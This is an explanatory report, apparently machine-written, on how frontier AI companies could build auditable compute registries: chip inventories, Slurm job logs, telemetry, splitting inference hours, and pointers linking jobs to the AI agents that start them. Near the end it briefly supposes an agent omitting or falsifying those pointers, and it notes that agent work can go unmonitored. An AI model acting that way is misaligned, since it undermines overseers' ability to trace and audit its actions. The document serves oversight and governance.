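# Compute Registries and Auditable Usage Logs at Frontier AI Companies

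## What a compute registry is and why outsiders want one

A compute registry is a company's internal record of what its AI chips did. "Compute" means computing power, measured in chip time or arithmetic performed. The registry links the chips, the jobs that ran on them and the models those jobs produced. Someone with access could trace a finished model back to the machines, hours and people behind it, or start from a data center and account for its chips' time. The companies in question are frontier developers, the few that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

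Neither the term "compute registry" nor the practice is standard yet. Companies track compute because it is their largest expense and their teams compete for it. Outsiders want the same numbers to judge how fast AI is likely to advance, to see whether a model falls under a law, and to check what companies publish about the danger of their own systems.

### How a frontier company uses its chips

Companies network AI chips into clusters and manage each cluster as one pool. A researcher who needs chips submits a job, which is one piece of work such as a training run, and scheduling software finds available chips and starts the job. The software also keeps a scheduler log, which records what each job was, who ran it, when and where it ran, and how many chips it used.

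Training, the best-known kind of job, begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It continues with reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Companies also run many smaller experiments around each large run, to test whether an idea works before committing a cluster to it.

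After training a model, the company may run it to answer customers' requests. It records this work in a usage log, which shows who made each request, which model answered and how many tokens (short chunks of text) the model processed. The company may also use a model for its own work, which is called internal deployment whether or not the model is ever released. Staff and automated agents may write code with a model for months before the public learns of it. Some chips sit idle because they are spares, broken or not yet switched on.

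The usual unit for the size of a training run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. An Nvidia H100, the field's standard reference chip, has a theoretical peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Real jobs run slower because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. A job's utilisation is the share of the peak it achieves, and 40% is a reasonable round figure for a large run. Some legal duties begin at 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, a single H100 would take about 7,900 years to perform that many operations, while a cluster of 100,000 would take 29 days.

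Frontier companies now have chips on that scale and well beyond it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the world's AI computing power equals around 20 million H100s, and that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of it at the end of 2025, or two to three million H100-equivalents. Epoch, a research group, calls these estimates tentative. Spending has grown even faster than the hardware. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

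### One entry, three records

Suppose a company runs a single job to make its general model better at programming. Every particular below is invented.

| Record | What it holds | The imagined entry |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | Which chips, how many, for how long | Cluster B; 2,048 H100s; ten days in March; 491,520 H100-hours |
| Project | Who ran the job and for what purpose | A named researcher; the coding project; training |
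| Model lineage | What the job started from and what it produced | Started from the company's base model; used practice problems that an earlier model wrote in job 118; produced the coding model |

At 40% utilisation those hours amount to about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 1% of 10²⁶. This figure leaves out the compute used by job 118 and by the run that made the base model, both of which can be traced through the lineage line. Someone who read only this entry would underestimate the compute behind the coding model.

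None of the three records is enough on its own. The scheduler log shows that 2,048 chips were busy, and perhaps that the job had a cryptic name. A project budget lists hours and people but no models, and a model's documentation usually describes the earlier models it was built from but gives no hours. The registry links the three records, and most of the work of building one goes into making those links reliable.

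The nearest thing to a published template is in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, where Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that companies should show verifiably how they divide their compute. They propose a database that accounts for all of it. An entry for a research job would list its owner, chip type, time window, chip-hours, code and datasets, along with pointers to any jobs or AI agents it started and to the agent that started it. The last pointer is included because agents now launch jobs themselves, and a log that named only people could not fully trace where those jobs came from. However, the research entries have no field for the model a job produced, so nobody can add up how much compute went into a model.

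### The other kind of registry

When governments and academics talk about AI registries, they usually mean a national register that a government keeps, with an entry for each model that companies file. A company's internal registry has an entry for each job instead.

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed a national registry in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023), a few months after OpenAI released GPT-4. They wanted to set the registration threshold slightly above GPT-4's capabilities. Developers of models above the threshold would have to tell the government, in confidence, each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be unlawful, so customers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration. They compared the duty to the registration of companies, securities dealers and laboratories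 that handle dangerous pathogens, and wanted registration to be the only requirement at first.

A year later, *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, including Hadfield, 2024) developed the idea in detail. Companies would file before public deployment and confirm or update each entry twice a year. Filings would cover the compute used for training, retraining and post-training, as well as data, architecture, security and test results. Fines would be a percentage of annual turnover.

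A government with such a register would know who has built what, something it largely did not know in 2023, but it would still see little of what happens inside a company. Under the 2024 design, companies don't have to file until they deploy a model publicly, so a model kept for internal use could stay off the register, and experiments and abandoned runs would never appear. Officials would also have little way to tell how a company calculated the compute figure it filed, since the calculation would be in the company's internal registry.

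### The case for publishing training compute

On 7 December 2026, three writers at Our World in Data, a research site that publishes statistics on large global problems, argued that AI companies should have to report how much compute they use to train their models. *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler, 2026) starts from recent promises of openness by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The writers chose training compute partly because, they reasoned, companies already have this number and could publish it at once, whereas reporting security incidents or risk tests takes new systems.

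Their main argument is that outsiders need compute figures to forecast AI progress. AI has improved because companies used more compute for training and because researchers found better methods, which the article calls know-how. More compute requires chip factories, power plants and grid connections that take years to build, while know-how has no such physical constraint. Progress may slow as those constraints take effect if compute has driven most of it, but if know-how has, capabilities could keep advancing rapidly and leave governments little time to react. Outsiders cannot tell which factor has mattered more without knowing how much compute went into each model.

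Outsiders currently rely on a patchwork of disclosures and estimates. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* charts figures that Epoch AI collects and marks which ones came from the developer. Most are Epoch's indirect estimates, which can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more, according to the article. (Ritchie (2026) makes the case more briefly in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, but writes "as much as a factor of 30", which makes 30 the maximum error.) If an estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP were off by up to a factor of 30, the true value could be anywhere from about 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁷, and a reader could not tell whether the model was above or below a 10²⁶ threshold.

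About half of the models have no estimate, and most of those are at the frontier. In Ritchie's timeline of the leading models, none has a figure from its own developer, and researchers cannot offer even a crude guess for almost all of those from the past year. An outsider can estimate training compute from a model's size and the amount of its training data, or from the number of chips and the length of the run, but companies now seldom disclose either pair. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly scoring of developers' openness, lists training compute among the subjects on which companies are most opaque. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the new edition also added indicators and companies, so some of the drop may reflect a harder test.

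The demand is reasonable, but meeting it is harder than "they have this data already" suggests. A company knows how long its chips spent on a big run, but companies may use different rules for whether the total includes the data-generating jobs, the failed attempts and the base model underneath. Kevin Lacker, a reader commenting on Ritchie's post, raised a version of this objection. He said there are several ways of reporting FLOP, so the companies' figures would not be consistent with one another. Companies can address this by publishing the counting rule with the number, so it is a poor reason to publish nothing.

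A harder problem is that developing know-how also takes compute. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and a company can use many more chips for experiments while its final training runs stay the same size. Estimates of how much AI speeds up research can depend heavily on whether they account for this compute, as a dispute from November 2026 shows. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, METR attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has every incentive to give them more chips too, and that accounting for those extra chips brings AI's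 share below half.

One model he uses makes software progress proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the compute available for research. If progress doubled in speed while research compute stayed flat, labour must have grown about 3.5-fold, since 3.5^0.55 is roughly 2. If research compute also doubled, labour need only have doubled. The same speed-up therefore fits very different accounts of what AI is contributing, and these lead to different policy conclusions. Tadepalli's reading favours rules that restrict research compute. The exponents are debatable, but Anthropic could look up the value of C. Outsiders would need compute hours by project to work it out, because training compute for each model would not be enough.

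### What companies disclose today

AI companies usually keep their compute use secret, mostly for competitive reasons, but this secrecy loosened a little in the second half of 2026. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave a snapshot of how the company allocates compute. It included an estimate that safety work took about 6% of the company's research compute in one July week, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). On 4 December, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded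 such disclosures have a competitive downside but thought the question now mattered more than continued secrecy.

That statement is useful but limited as a summary, because "most" leaves out some models without naming them. Within a day, commenters on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) were trying to work out which ones, and one guessed that the largest Claude models were above the line and several of the mid-sized ones below it. IT之家 reported that McCandlish also said much of the recent improvement has come from better algorithms and not only from added compute. Our World in Data wants to measure how much each contributed, but so far the public has only one company's statement to go on.

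A few outsiders have seen more. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it non-public information, including how they use their models internally. For the later study of Anthropic, METR's access extended to "training compute in each domain", as quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The public learned much less, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. The access METR describes consists of metrics, test scores, forecasts and interviews, and does not include records of individual jobs, from which a reviewer could rebuild a total. Anthropic had already said in September that it planned to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment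 teams.

As of early December 2026, no company is known to have published a full compute registry or opened one to auditors. Some of the tools for doing this well are also immature. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists classifying computing jobs, verifying what a job really was, and conducting verifiable audits among the field's unsolved technical problems.

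A company has to take four steps to turn the logs it already keeps into a figure that outsiders can rely on. It must record all its chips, jobs and models, protect that record so that nobody can secretly change an entry after seeing an inconvenient total, give outside reviewers enough access to test the entries, and then report the result. Readers of a risk report or legal filing then have more than the company's word for the figure. The later steps can still miss something omitted from the original record. If a cluster is left off the list, every job that ran there is missing too, and the remaining logs may still look complete.

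## Listing the chips, cluster by cluster

A registry has to start with a complete list of the chips a company can use. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that a company could get around nearly any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on compute that nobody effectively monitors. That includes limits that do not mention compute, such as a required delay before staff may use a new model.

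The list is harder to compile because the leading companies mostly don't buy their own chips and keep them in their own buildings.

### Whose chips the leading companies use

These estimates for the end of 2025 come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are the AI labs inside Google and Meta.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main source of chips |
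|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta |

The ranges are wide because outsiders have to estimate the totals from indirect evidence. For OpenAI, Epoch started with the 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity that the company disclosed, inferred the mix of chips from Nvidia's sales, and used both to estimate the total. A second calculation, from OpenAI's reported cloud spending, gave a similar total of 1.64 million. For Anthropic, the main evidence was OpenAI's guess, in a memo to investors, that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. DeepMind's figure rests on a rough judgment that the lab gets around half of Google's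 AI compute.

Anthropic has an especially complicated supply of chips. It trains and runs its Claude models on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which it gets under several kinds of contract. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, pieces these together largely from other companies' filings. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two clusters, and either side can cancel on ninety days' notice. A financing vehicle bought Google chips and leases them to Anthropic. A twenty-year lease covers about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky site, for delivery in 2027 and 2028. Another deal, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, appears in a press release from the cloud company CoreWeave but in none of its securities filings. A list of Anthropic's own property would include almost none of this.

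The company has to build its inventory from machines that exist. Contracts are also a poor guide, because many of the chips they cover have yet to arrive. In *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Downing (2026) reported about $800 billion of TPU and GPU contracts, compared with a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of the year. Some of the chips may never arrive. In *Anthropic, Amended*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) counted $213.8 billion of commitments that one side may be able to end or that depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals.

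### What a cluster entry records

Consider a second invented company, unrelated to the coding job described earlier. It has two clusters, and its entries for them might look like this:

| Field | Cluster A | Cluster B |
|---|---|---|
| Site | The company's own data center | A cloud provider's data center |
| Owner | The company | The cloud provider |
| Operator | The company | The cloud provider |
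| Chips | 50,000 Nvidia H100s | 20,000 chips of a newer type |
| In service | From March 2024, no end date | January 2026 to December 2028 |
| Network limits | One job can use all 50,000 chips | One job can use all 20,000 chips; slow link to Cluster A |
| Who may schedule work | Research teams; the customer-serving system | Research teams; the customer-serving system |
| Spare and broken chips | In the count, with dates out of use | In the count, with dates from the provider's repair records |

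Site, owner and operator need separate lines because they can point to three different parties. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers can use many clusters remotely, so a cluster's location doesn't show who uses it. Ownership doesn't show this either. Epoch AI's data on chip owners credits rented chips to the cloud company, so most of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use appears under other companies' names. Some data centers have several owners, including outside investors. Naming the operator is useful because it has its own records of power use and repairs, which an auditor can compare with the AI company's.

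A chip count is a poor measure of computing power unless the chip types are also known. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the combined computing power of those shipments doubled because the mix shifted to more powerful chips.

A cluster entry should record both the delivery date and the date the chips started work, because chips can sit in boxes for weeks or months and people disagree about which date to use. Dean and Larsen count new racks as idle capacity, whereas Epoch AI tries to leave them out. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but Epoch estimates that only 12 to 16 million were running. Its 10% to 15% figure for OpenAI is a share of the running chips, which comes to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The same share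 of all chips sold would be two to three million.

The network limits show how big a job the cluster could run. Twenty thousand chips on one fast network can train a model together, but the same number spread over ten sites would spend much of their time waiting for data. The scheduling line shows which logs the company must collect. Research jobs and customer requests often go through separate systems, so a company that collected logs from only one would miss the rest of the cluster's work.

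The count includes spare and broken chips. In Dean and Larsen's example, 7% of compute is idle, including downtime and "hot spares", working chips kept ready to replace failed ones. If a company could leave such chips off the list, it could also leave off busy chips by labeling them spare or broken, and nobody would ask what jobs they had run.

### Which chips belong on the list

The safest rule is to list every chip used at the company's direction, whoever owns it, and to note the arrangement in each entry. Narrower rules take less work to follow, but each leaves out some of these chips.

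A list of owned chips would leave out nearly all the chips OpenAI and Anthropic use. Adding long leases and large cloud contracts would cover most of the missing chips, but companies also rent chips at short notice when they need more than they have. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic's amended filing lists $5.0 billion of this short-term compute for a single quarter. A company could rent chips for a whole training run and return them before the next inventory. Because chips rented by the hour have no fixed count, the company should record the hours it was billed for instead.

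Chips that partners use to run a developer's models are harder to count. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to other developers' models on their own clouds. Anthropic pays for the compute behind sales of its models on these clouds and books all the revenue, so Epoch AI counts that compute as Anthropic's. Under OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, OpenAI used to book 20% of the revenue without paying for the chips, and it has received no share since April 2026, so Epoch leaves those chips out. Including or excluding partners' chips can change a developer's total by 10% to 25%. There is a good argument for leaving them out of capacity, because the developer may be unable to move them to research. But a registry that omitted them would understate how much the developer's models are used. A registry can solve both problems by listing each partner's chips separately, outside the main total.

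When an AI lab belongs to a larger corporate group, the registry needs a rule for which of the group's chips to list. Google rents out many of its chips and uses others for search and advertising. If DeepMind listed only its official allocation, a research run on chips borrowed from another division would not show up. Listing every chip at Google would close the gap, but much of the list would cover chips used for advertising. One workable compromise is to list all the group's clusters briefly and give full entries for any on which the AI lab can schedule work.

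Companies also rent chips to their competitors. In 2026 xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Those chips could be counted twice if both companies report them, or missed if each leaves the reporting to the other. Both should list the cluster and assign its hours to whichever company schedules the work.

The last category is work bought from other companies. A developer can pay a contractor to generate training data or run experiments, and receive the results without running any chips itself. Dean and Larsen rank this outside compute among the loopholes that worry them most, partly because companies can start using it without meaning to deceive anyone. They want each company to state in its reports that it is not doing this. A company that buys such work could require the supplier to report the chip-hours,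 and enter them as purchased compute. If the supplier will not report them, the registry should at least show the contract and mark the hours as unknown.

### Converting chips into one unit

To add Cluster A to Cluster B, the company must decide how many H100s each newer chip is worth. The usual method, which Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) describes, is to divide the chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second. The H100 processes 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, which are longer and more precise. If a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch uses its 16-bit speed. By this method, Google's TPUv7 is worth about 2.3 H100s and Nvidia's GB200 about 2.5. Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion operations a second, is worth 0.66.

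Anyone with the datasheets can repeat the calculation, which is a major advantage. But it compares only one kind of speed, and Epoch AI itself cautions that chips have different strengths and weaknesses.

Changing the number format alone can double how many H100s a B200 is equivalent to. Nvidia's B200 can perform 9,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. Its 8-bit speed is half that, and the H100 has no 4-bit mode. So a B200 equals about 2.3 H100s when both use 8-bit arithmetic, but about 4.5 when the B200 uses 4-bit and the H100 uses 8-bit.

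A chip's memory can matter as much as its arithmetic speed. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, so its weight is 1. But it has 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80, and can read 4.8 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35. When a model writes text, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. An H200 counts as 1.4 H100s if the weight is based on memory reading speed.

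The effect is large enough to change estimates for the whole industry. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) introduced an index for Epoch that covers memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed. Li then applied the index to chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold that year, while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold.

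Software can also make a chip more useful for one job than another. *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) describes Trainium as historically strong at running finished models but weaker for research training, because Amazon's software did not support enough of the new model designs that researchers try. The software is catching up. A single weight of 0.66 for Trainium2 would hide the difference between the two uses.

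A company could instead measure the ratio by running the same job on both chips. Public benchmarks offer a start. In November 2026, Google (2026) published ten results for its own TPUs and Nvidia's chips from MLPerf Training, an industry test of how fast systems train specified models. But results depend on how well engineers have adapted the model to the chip. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* advises customers not to expect a model trained on one chip to perform well on another without adjustment. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026), in *The Iron(wood) Throne*, reported that TPUv7 gave up to 50% more performance per dollar than two Nvidia chips on one model, but that figure depends on prices, so it cannot be used as a weight.

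The datasheet ratio is the better choice for the main total. It is crude, but a reader can check it, and a company cannot adjust it to suit the month's results. The company should publish its ratios, as Dean and Larsen recommend, and keep the unconverted hours for each chip type, so that an auditor who prefers another weight can recalculate the total. These weights are only for adding up chip time. Calculating how much arithmetic went into a particular model requires the speed each chip actually reached on the job.

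### A month's capacity

The invented company gives each chip in Cluster B a weight of 2.5, so the 20,000 chips there count as 50,000 H100s, the same as Cluster A. A 30-day month has 720 hours:

(50,000 × 1 + 20,000 × 2.5) × 720 = 100,000 × 720 = 72 million H100-equivalent hours

This figure is an upper limit because it includes time when chips are spare, broken or between jobs. The company can later check its logged work and idle time against it.

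With a weight of 2.0, Cluster B would count as only 40,000 H100s, and the total would fall by 7.2 million hours to 64.8 million. That drop equals what 10,000 H100s provide in a month, even though the chips are the same. Cluster B's share of the total would also fall, from 50% to 44%. If the company did most of its research there, research would appear to be a smaller part of its work. A company that changes a weight should recalculate earlier months too, or readers may mistake the new ratio for a change in how the chips were used.

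## Recording jobs and assigning them to projects

An inventory shows how many hours a company's chips could have run. To show how it used those hours, the company also needs a record of every job. The scheduler log provides most of this record, but servers that answer requests need a different kind.

### One job, from submission to completion

Take the invented coding job described earlier, which ran on 2,048 H100s for ten days. Suppose it ran under Slurm, an open-source scheduler that Meta and others use for AI research, and that a machine failed after four days. Slurm's *sacct*, the manual page for the command that prints job records, lists more than 100 fields. These are the most useful ones:

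| Step | Slurm fields | Imagined entry |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | JobID, User, Account, SubmitLine, Submit | 131; a named researcher; coding; the full command; 2 March, 09:00 |
| First start | Start, AllocTRES (resources allocated), NodeList | 2 March, 12:00; 2,048 H100s; the names of 256 machines |
| Failure | End, State, FailedNode | 6 March, 12:00; NODE_FAIL; the machine that failed |
| Second start | Start, Restarts, SLUID (an identifier for each run of a job) | 6 March, 13:00; 1; a new identifier |
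| Completion | End, State, ExitCode | 12 March, 13:00; COMPLETED; 0 |

The company calculates H100-hours by multiplying the number of chips by the running time. The first run used 2,048 × 96 = 196,608 H100-hours and the second used 2,048 × 144 = 294,912, for a total of 491,520. The three hours in the queue don't count because the job held no chips during that time.

The total depends on how the company queries Slurm. By default, Slurm shows only the latest run of a restarted job, so the first 196,608 hours, 40% of the total, would be missing. Slurm also writes one entry for the whole job and another for each step inside it, so adding up every line could count the same hours twice. The default query covers only one cluster since midnight, and ordinary users see only their own jobs. For a monthly total, the company should request all clusters, users and runs, leave out the steps, and count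 only the hours that fall within the month.

A job number also does not reliably correspond to one piece of work. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two Meta clusters that automatically restart a job under the same number after a hardware failure. But no job there may run for more than seven days, so a ten-day training run would need at least two job numbers. Interruptions are common in large runs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites 419 in 54 days on 16,000 chips, about one every three hours, and argues for tracking a training session separately from the software containers it runs in. A registry can track sessions this way by giving each run its own number and attaching that number to every job in the run.

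Assigning the job to a project takes more care. Slurm's Account field is often the closest match to a project, because companies use accounts to set quotas. At Meta, each project's allocation caps the number of chips its group can hold. But one team may run several projects from a single account, and a researcher who is short of quota has a reason to assign a job to whichever project has spare chips. Slurm's WCKey, a second label that groups jobs across accounts, could hold a project code. The company can reject jobs that lack a valid code and ask each project's leader to check a monthly list of the project's jobs. Classifying a project as safety or capabilities research requires a separate judgment, and no standard Slurm field records which model a job produced.

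### What chip telemetry adds

The scheduler log shows who held the chips, but a job can hold chips without using them. Telemetry, meaning regular readings from counters inside each chip, shows how busy the chip was. NVIDIA's monitoring software takes a reading every second by default, according to NVIDIA's *Profiling*.

The term "GPU utilisation" can be misleading. It means the share of time that any program was running on the chip, which can stay high during overhead, according to the Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference*. Two other readings are more informative. "SM activity" is the average share of time that the chip's processors had work assigned to them, including time spent waiting for memory. "Tensor activity" is the share of cycles in which the units that do most of the arithmetic in AI were running. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024)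 reports that on two clusters at Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2023, median GPU utilisation was 97% and 99%, but median SM activity was only about 40%.

To use these readings, the company has to match them to jobs. Under Slurm, it can match them by machine name and time. Kubernetes, another common scheduler, runs software in units called pods. NVIDIA's *GPU Profiling Metrics* describes a product that totals readings by chip, pod, workload and machine. The company can then find chips that were assigned to a job but idle, and chips that were busy when no job was on record.

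Telemetry can also give clues about the type of work. Large training runs keep thousands of chips busy at the same time, exchanging data, while the load on a model server rises and falls with demand. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that billing and basic technical data would probably let cloud providers classify some kinds of work and measure the compute they used.

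The readings are averages, however, and do not identify the code that produced them or explain slowdowns. *ARGUS* (2026), which describes a tracing system for clusters of more than 10,000 chips, notes that ordinary monitoring can detect a problem without showing whether the cause is blocked communication, stalled data loading or something else. The readings also have gaps, because engineers have to pause them on a machine when using some of Nvidia's more detailed tools. The registry should record those gaps as unknown, because storing them as zeros would make busy chips look idle.

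### What real cluster logs show

The two most detailed public studies predate the widespread use of AI agents to run experiments. The Shanghai data cover 4,704 Nvidia A100 chips from March to August 2023. The Kokolis study covers 11 months of work on 24,000 A100s, with four million jobs and more than 150 million chip-hours. Newer studies mostly cover smaller or academic clusters, and none describes a leading company in 2026 in comparable detail.

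In these logs, a small share of jobs used most of the chip time. On one of the Shanghai clusters, pretraining made up 3.2% of jobs and used 94% of chip time, while tests of models made up 92.9% of jobs and used 0.8%. *SAKURAONE* (2026) found a similar pattern in the logs of a single language-model project, where jobs on 17 or more machines made up 3.3% of the total and used 73.3% of chip time. An auditor who picked jobs at random from either log would mostly see small ones, so sampling in proportion to chip-hours is better.

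On Meta's clusters, by contrast, jobs using about 4,000 chips made up less than 1% of all jobs and took only 12% of the compute, because the clusters served many kinds of research. A company with a similar cluster could record all its big training runs and still miss most of its research compute.

The logs also show why a registry has to include jobs that did not finish. In Shanghai, about 40% of jobs failed, and completed jobs used only 20% to 30% of chip time. In *SAKURAONE*, failed jobs took 0.3% of chip time, but jobs that users cancelled took the largest share. Cancelled work isn't necessarily wasted, because researchers often don't know in advance how long a model should train and may stop it when the results look good enough. The exit state, which records how a job ended, therefore gives little idea of whether the company used the job's output.

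Failures also force jobs to repeat work, because a restarted job resumes from its last saved copy. If the coding job last saved its progress two hours before the failure, it would spend another 4,096 H100-hours redoing that work. Those hours belong in the cluster's total because the chips were busy. But Kokolis and colleagues had no reliable way to track this kind of loss across Meta's clusters, so they estimated it.

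Some chip time goes to waiting even when nothing fails. One coding test in Shanghai spent 29.5% of its time loading the model and preparing data, and another 19% checking the programs the model had written, which left the chips idle. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) studies this state on an academic cluster, where jobs held chips that were doing no work. It sorts jobs into training, serving and other groups by searching their details for keywords. The Shanghai researchers similarly relied on job names and the division that ran each job, and still classed some jobs as "other". Even people with full access to the logs had to infer what many of the jobs were.

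### Dividing a model server between customers and staff

A model server may run for weeks as a single job while it answers millions of requests. The scheduler log would show only how many chips the serving team held. If customers and staff use the same server, nobody could tell from that entry how much compute each group used.

The usage log records which account sent each request, so the company can use it to separate internal from external work. Outsiders may need that separation too. Lifland points out that an auditor needs it to verify a delay on internal use of a new model.

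Suppose a server uses 100 H100s for a day, or 2,400 H100-hours. The company could not divide these hours among projects by adding up how long each request took, because the server handles many requests at once and the total would far exceed 24 hours. It could divide them by token count instead, but some tokens take more chip time than others, because a model can read the tokens in a prompt together but must write its answer one token at a time. Suppose the company's tests show that writing a token takes five times as much chip time as reading one.

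| | Customers | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | 8 billion | 1 billion |
| Tokens written | 1 billion | 2 billion |
| Share of all tokens | 75% | 25% |
| Weighted tokens (read + 5 × written) | 13 billion | 11 billion |
| Share of weighted tokens | 54% | 46% |
| H100-hours by weighted tokens | 1,300 | 1,100 |

A plain token count would assign only 600 hours to staff use. The weighted count nearly doubles that because staff in this example are using the model to write large amounts of training data. Weights vary between models, so the company should measure one for each. It should also keep the original token counts so that an auditor can try another weight.

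If the server had no requests for a quarter of the day, the company could list 600 hours as idle and divide the other 1,800, giving 975 to customers and 825 to staff. That is better than spreading the idle time across both groups, which would make spare capacity look like use. Dividing by time is simpler when the groups use the server at different times, such as customers by day and staff by night.

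### The fields Dean and Larsen propose

The database Dean and Larsen proposed in November 2026 combines the two kinds of record. Every entry includes chip-hours, a chip type and a time window, and the other fields depend on the type of work. "Inference" means running a finished model. An API key is a code that identifies the account sending a request.

| Type of work | User | What ran | Text kept | Other fields |
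|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner | Code and datasets | None | Jobs and agents it started; the agent that started it |
| External inference | API key or login | Model and tokens | Transcript, with exceptions | Whether it feeds into training |
| Internal inference | API key | Model and tokens | Transcript, with exceptions | Whether it feeds into training; research jobs it launched |
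| Monitoring | Owner | Model and tokens | Transcript, with exceptions | The work it monitors |

The exceptions are for zero data retention, an arrangement under which the company doesn't keep a customer's prompts or the model's answers.

When a company trains on some of its customers' conversations, part of its serving compute is producing data for the next model. Without the training field, all of its serving compute would look like ordinary service. The monitoring field lets a reviewer see when no monitoring entry refers to an agent's work. The reviewer can then ask whether the agent went unmonitored or the record is incomplete.

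The boundary between research and internal inference needs a firmer rule. Dean and Larsen count the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning as internal inference, but those attempts may run inside the same job that trains the model. A company that logged the job under research and the attempts under inference could count the same chips twice. It should split the job's hours between the two categories or assign them all to one.

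The table also lacks some fields that Slurm already records, including the account, the number of chips and the exit state, and it has no number linking the jobs in one run. A company could add all of these without changing the design, and Dean and Larsen invite such revisions. In their account of the proposal, they say they published it relatively quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

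### Jobs that AI agents start

Imagine a researcher asks an agent to compare three sets of training data. The agent starts three jobs of 400 H100-hours each. Code in the third job starts a second agent, which launches a follow-up job of 1,200 H100-hours. The two agents also use 30 H100-hours on the company's internal model server. In total, the researcher's request led to 2,430 H100-hours of work.

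The scheduler log might put all four jobs under a shared account for agents, and the server time would be in another log. Dean and Larsen's pointers connect these records. The first agent's entry links to the three jobs it launched, and each job's entry links back. The third job's entry also links to the second agent, whose entry links to the follow-up job. Someone can start from the researcher's request and add up everything that came from it, or start from the follow-up job and find the person responsible.

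If the follow-up job lost its pointers, the cluster's total would still be right, but the experiment would appear to have used about half as much compute as it did. A reviewer can catch some of these losses because each link should be recorded in both entries. For example, if an agent's entry lists a job but the job's entry lists no agent, the job's pointer to the agent is missing.

Each agent session needs its own identifier, because if an agent uses a researcher's login, the records will show one person running hundreds of jobs overnight. The software that submits jobs should write the pointers in each job's record, since an agent could omit them or enter the wrong number. Slurm's comment field would be a poor place for them because staff can change a comment later.

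Pointers can miss an agent's contribution to a job, though. If an agent rewrites a program that a person runs the next day, neither pointer will connect the agent to that job because the agent did not start it. A reviewer would have to look for the agent's contribution in the code's history.

### Customers with zero data retention

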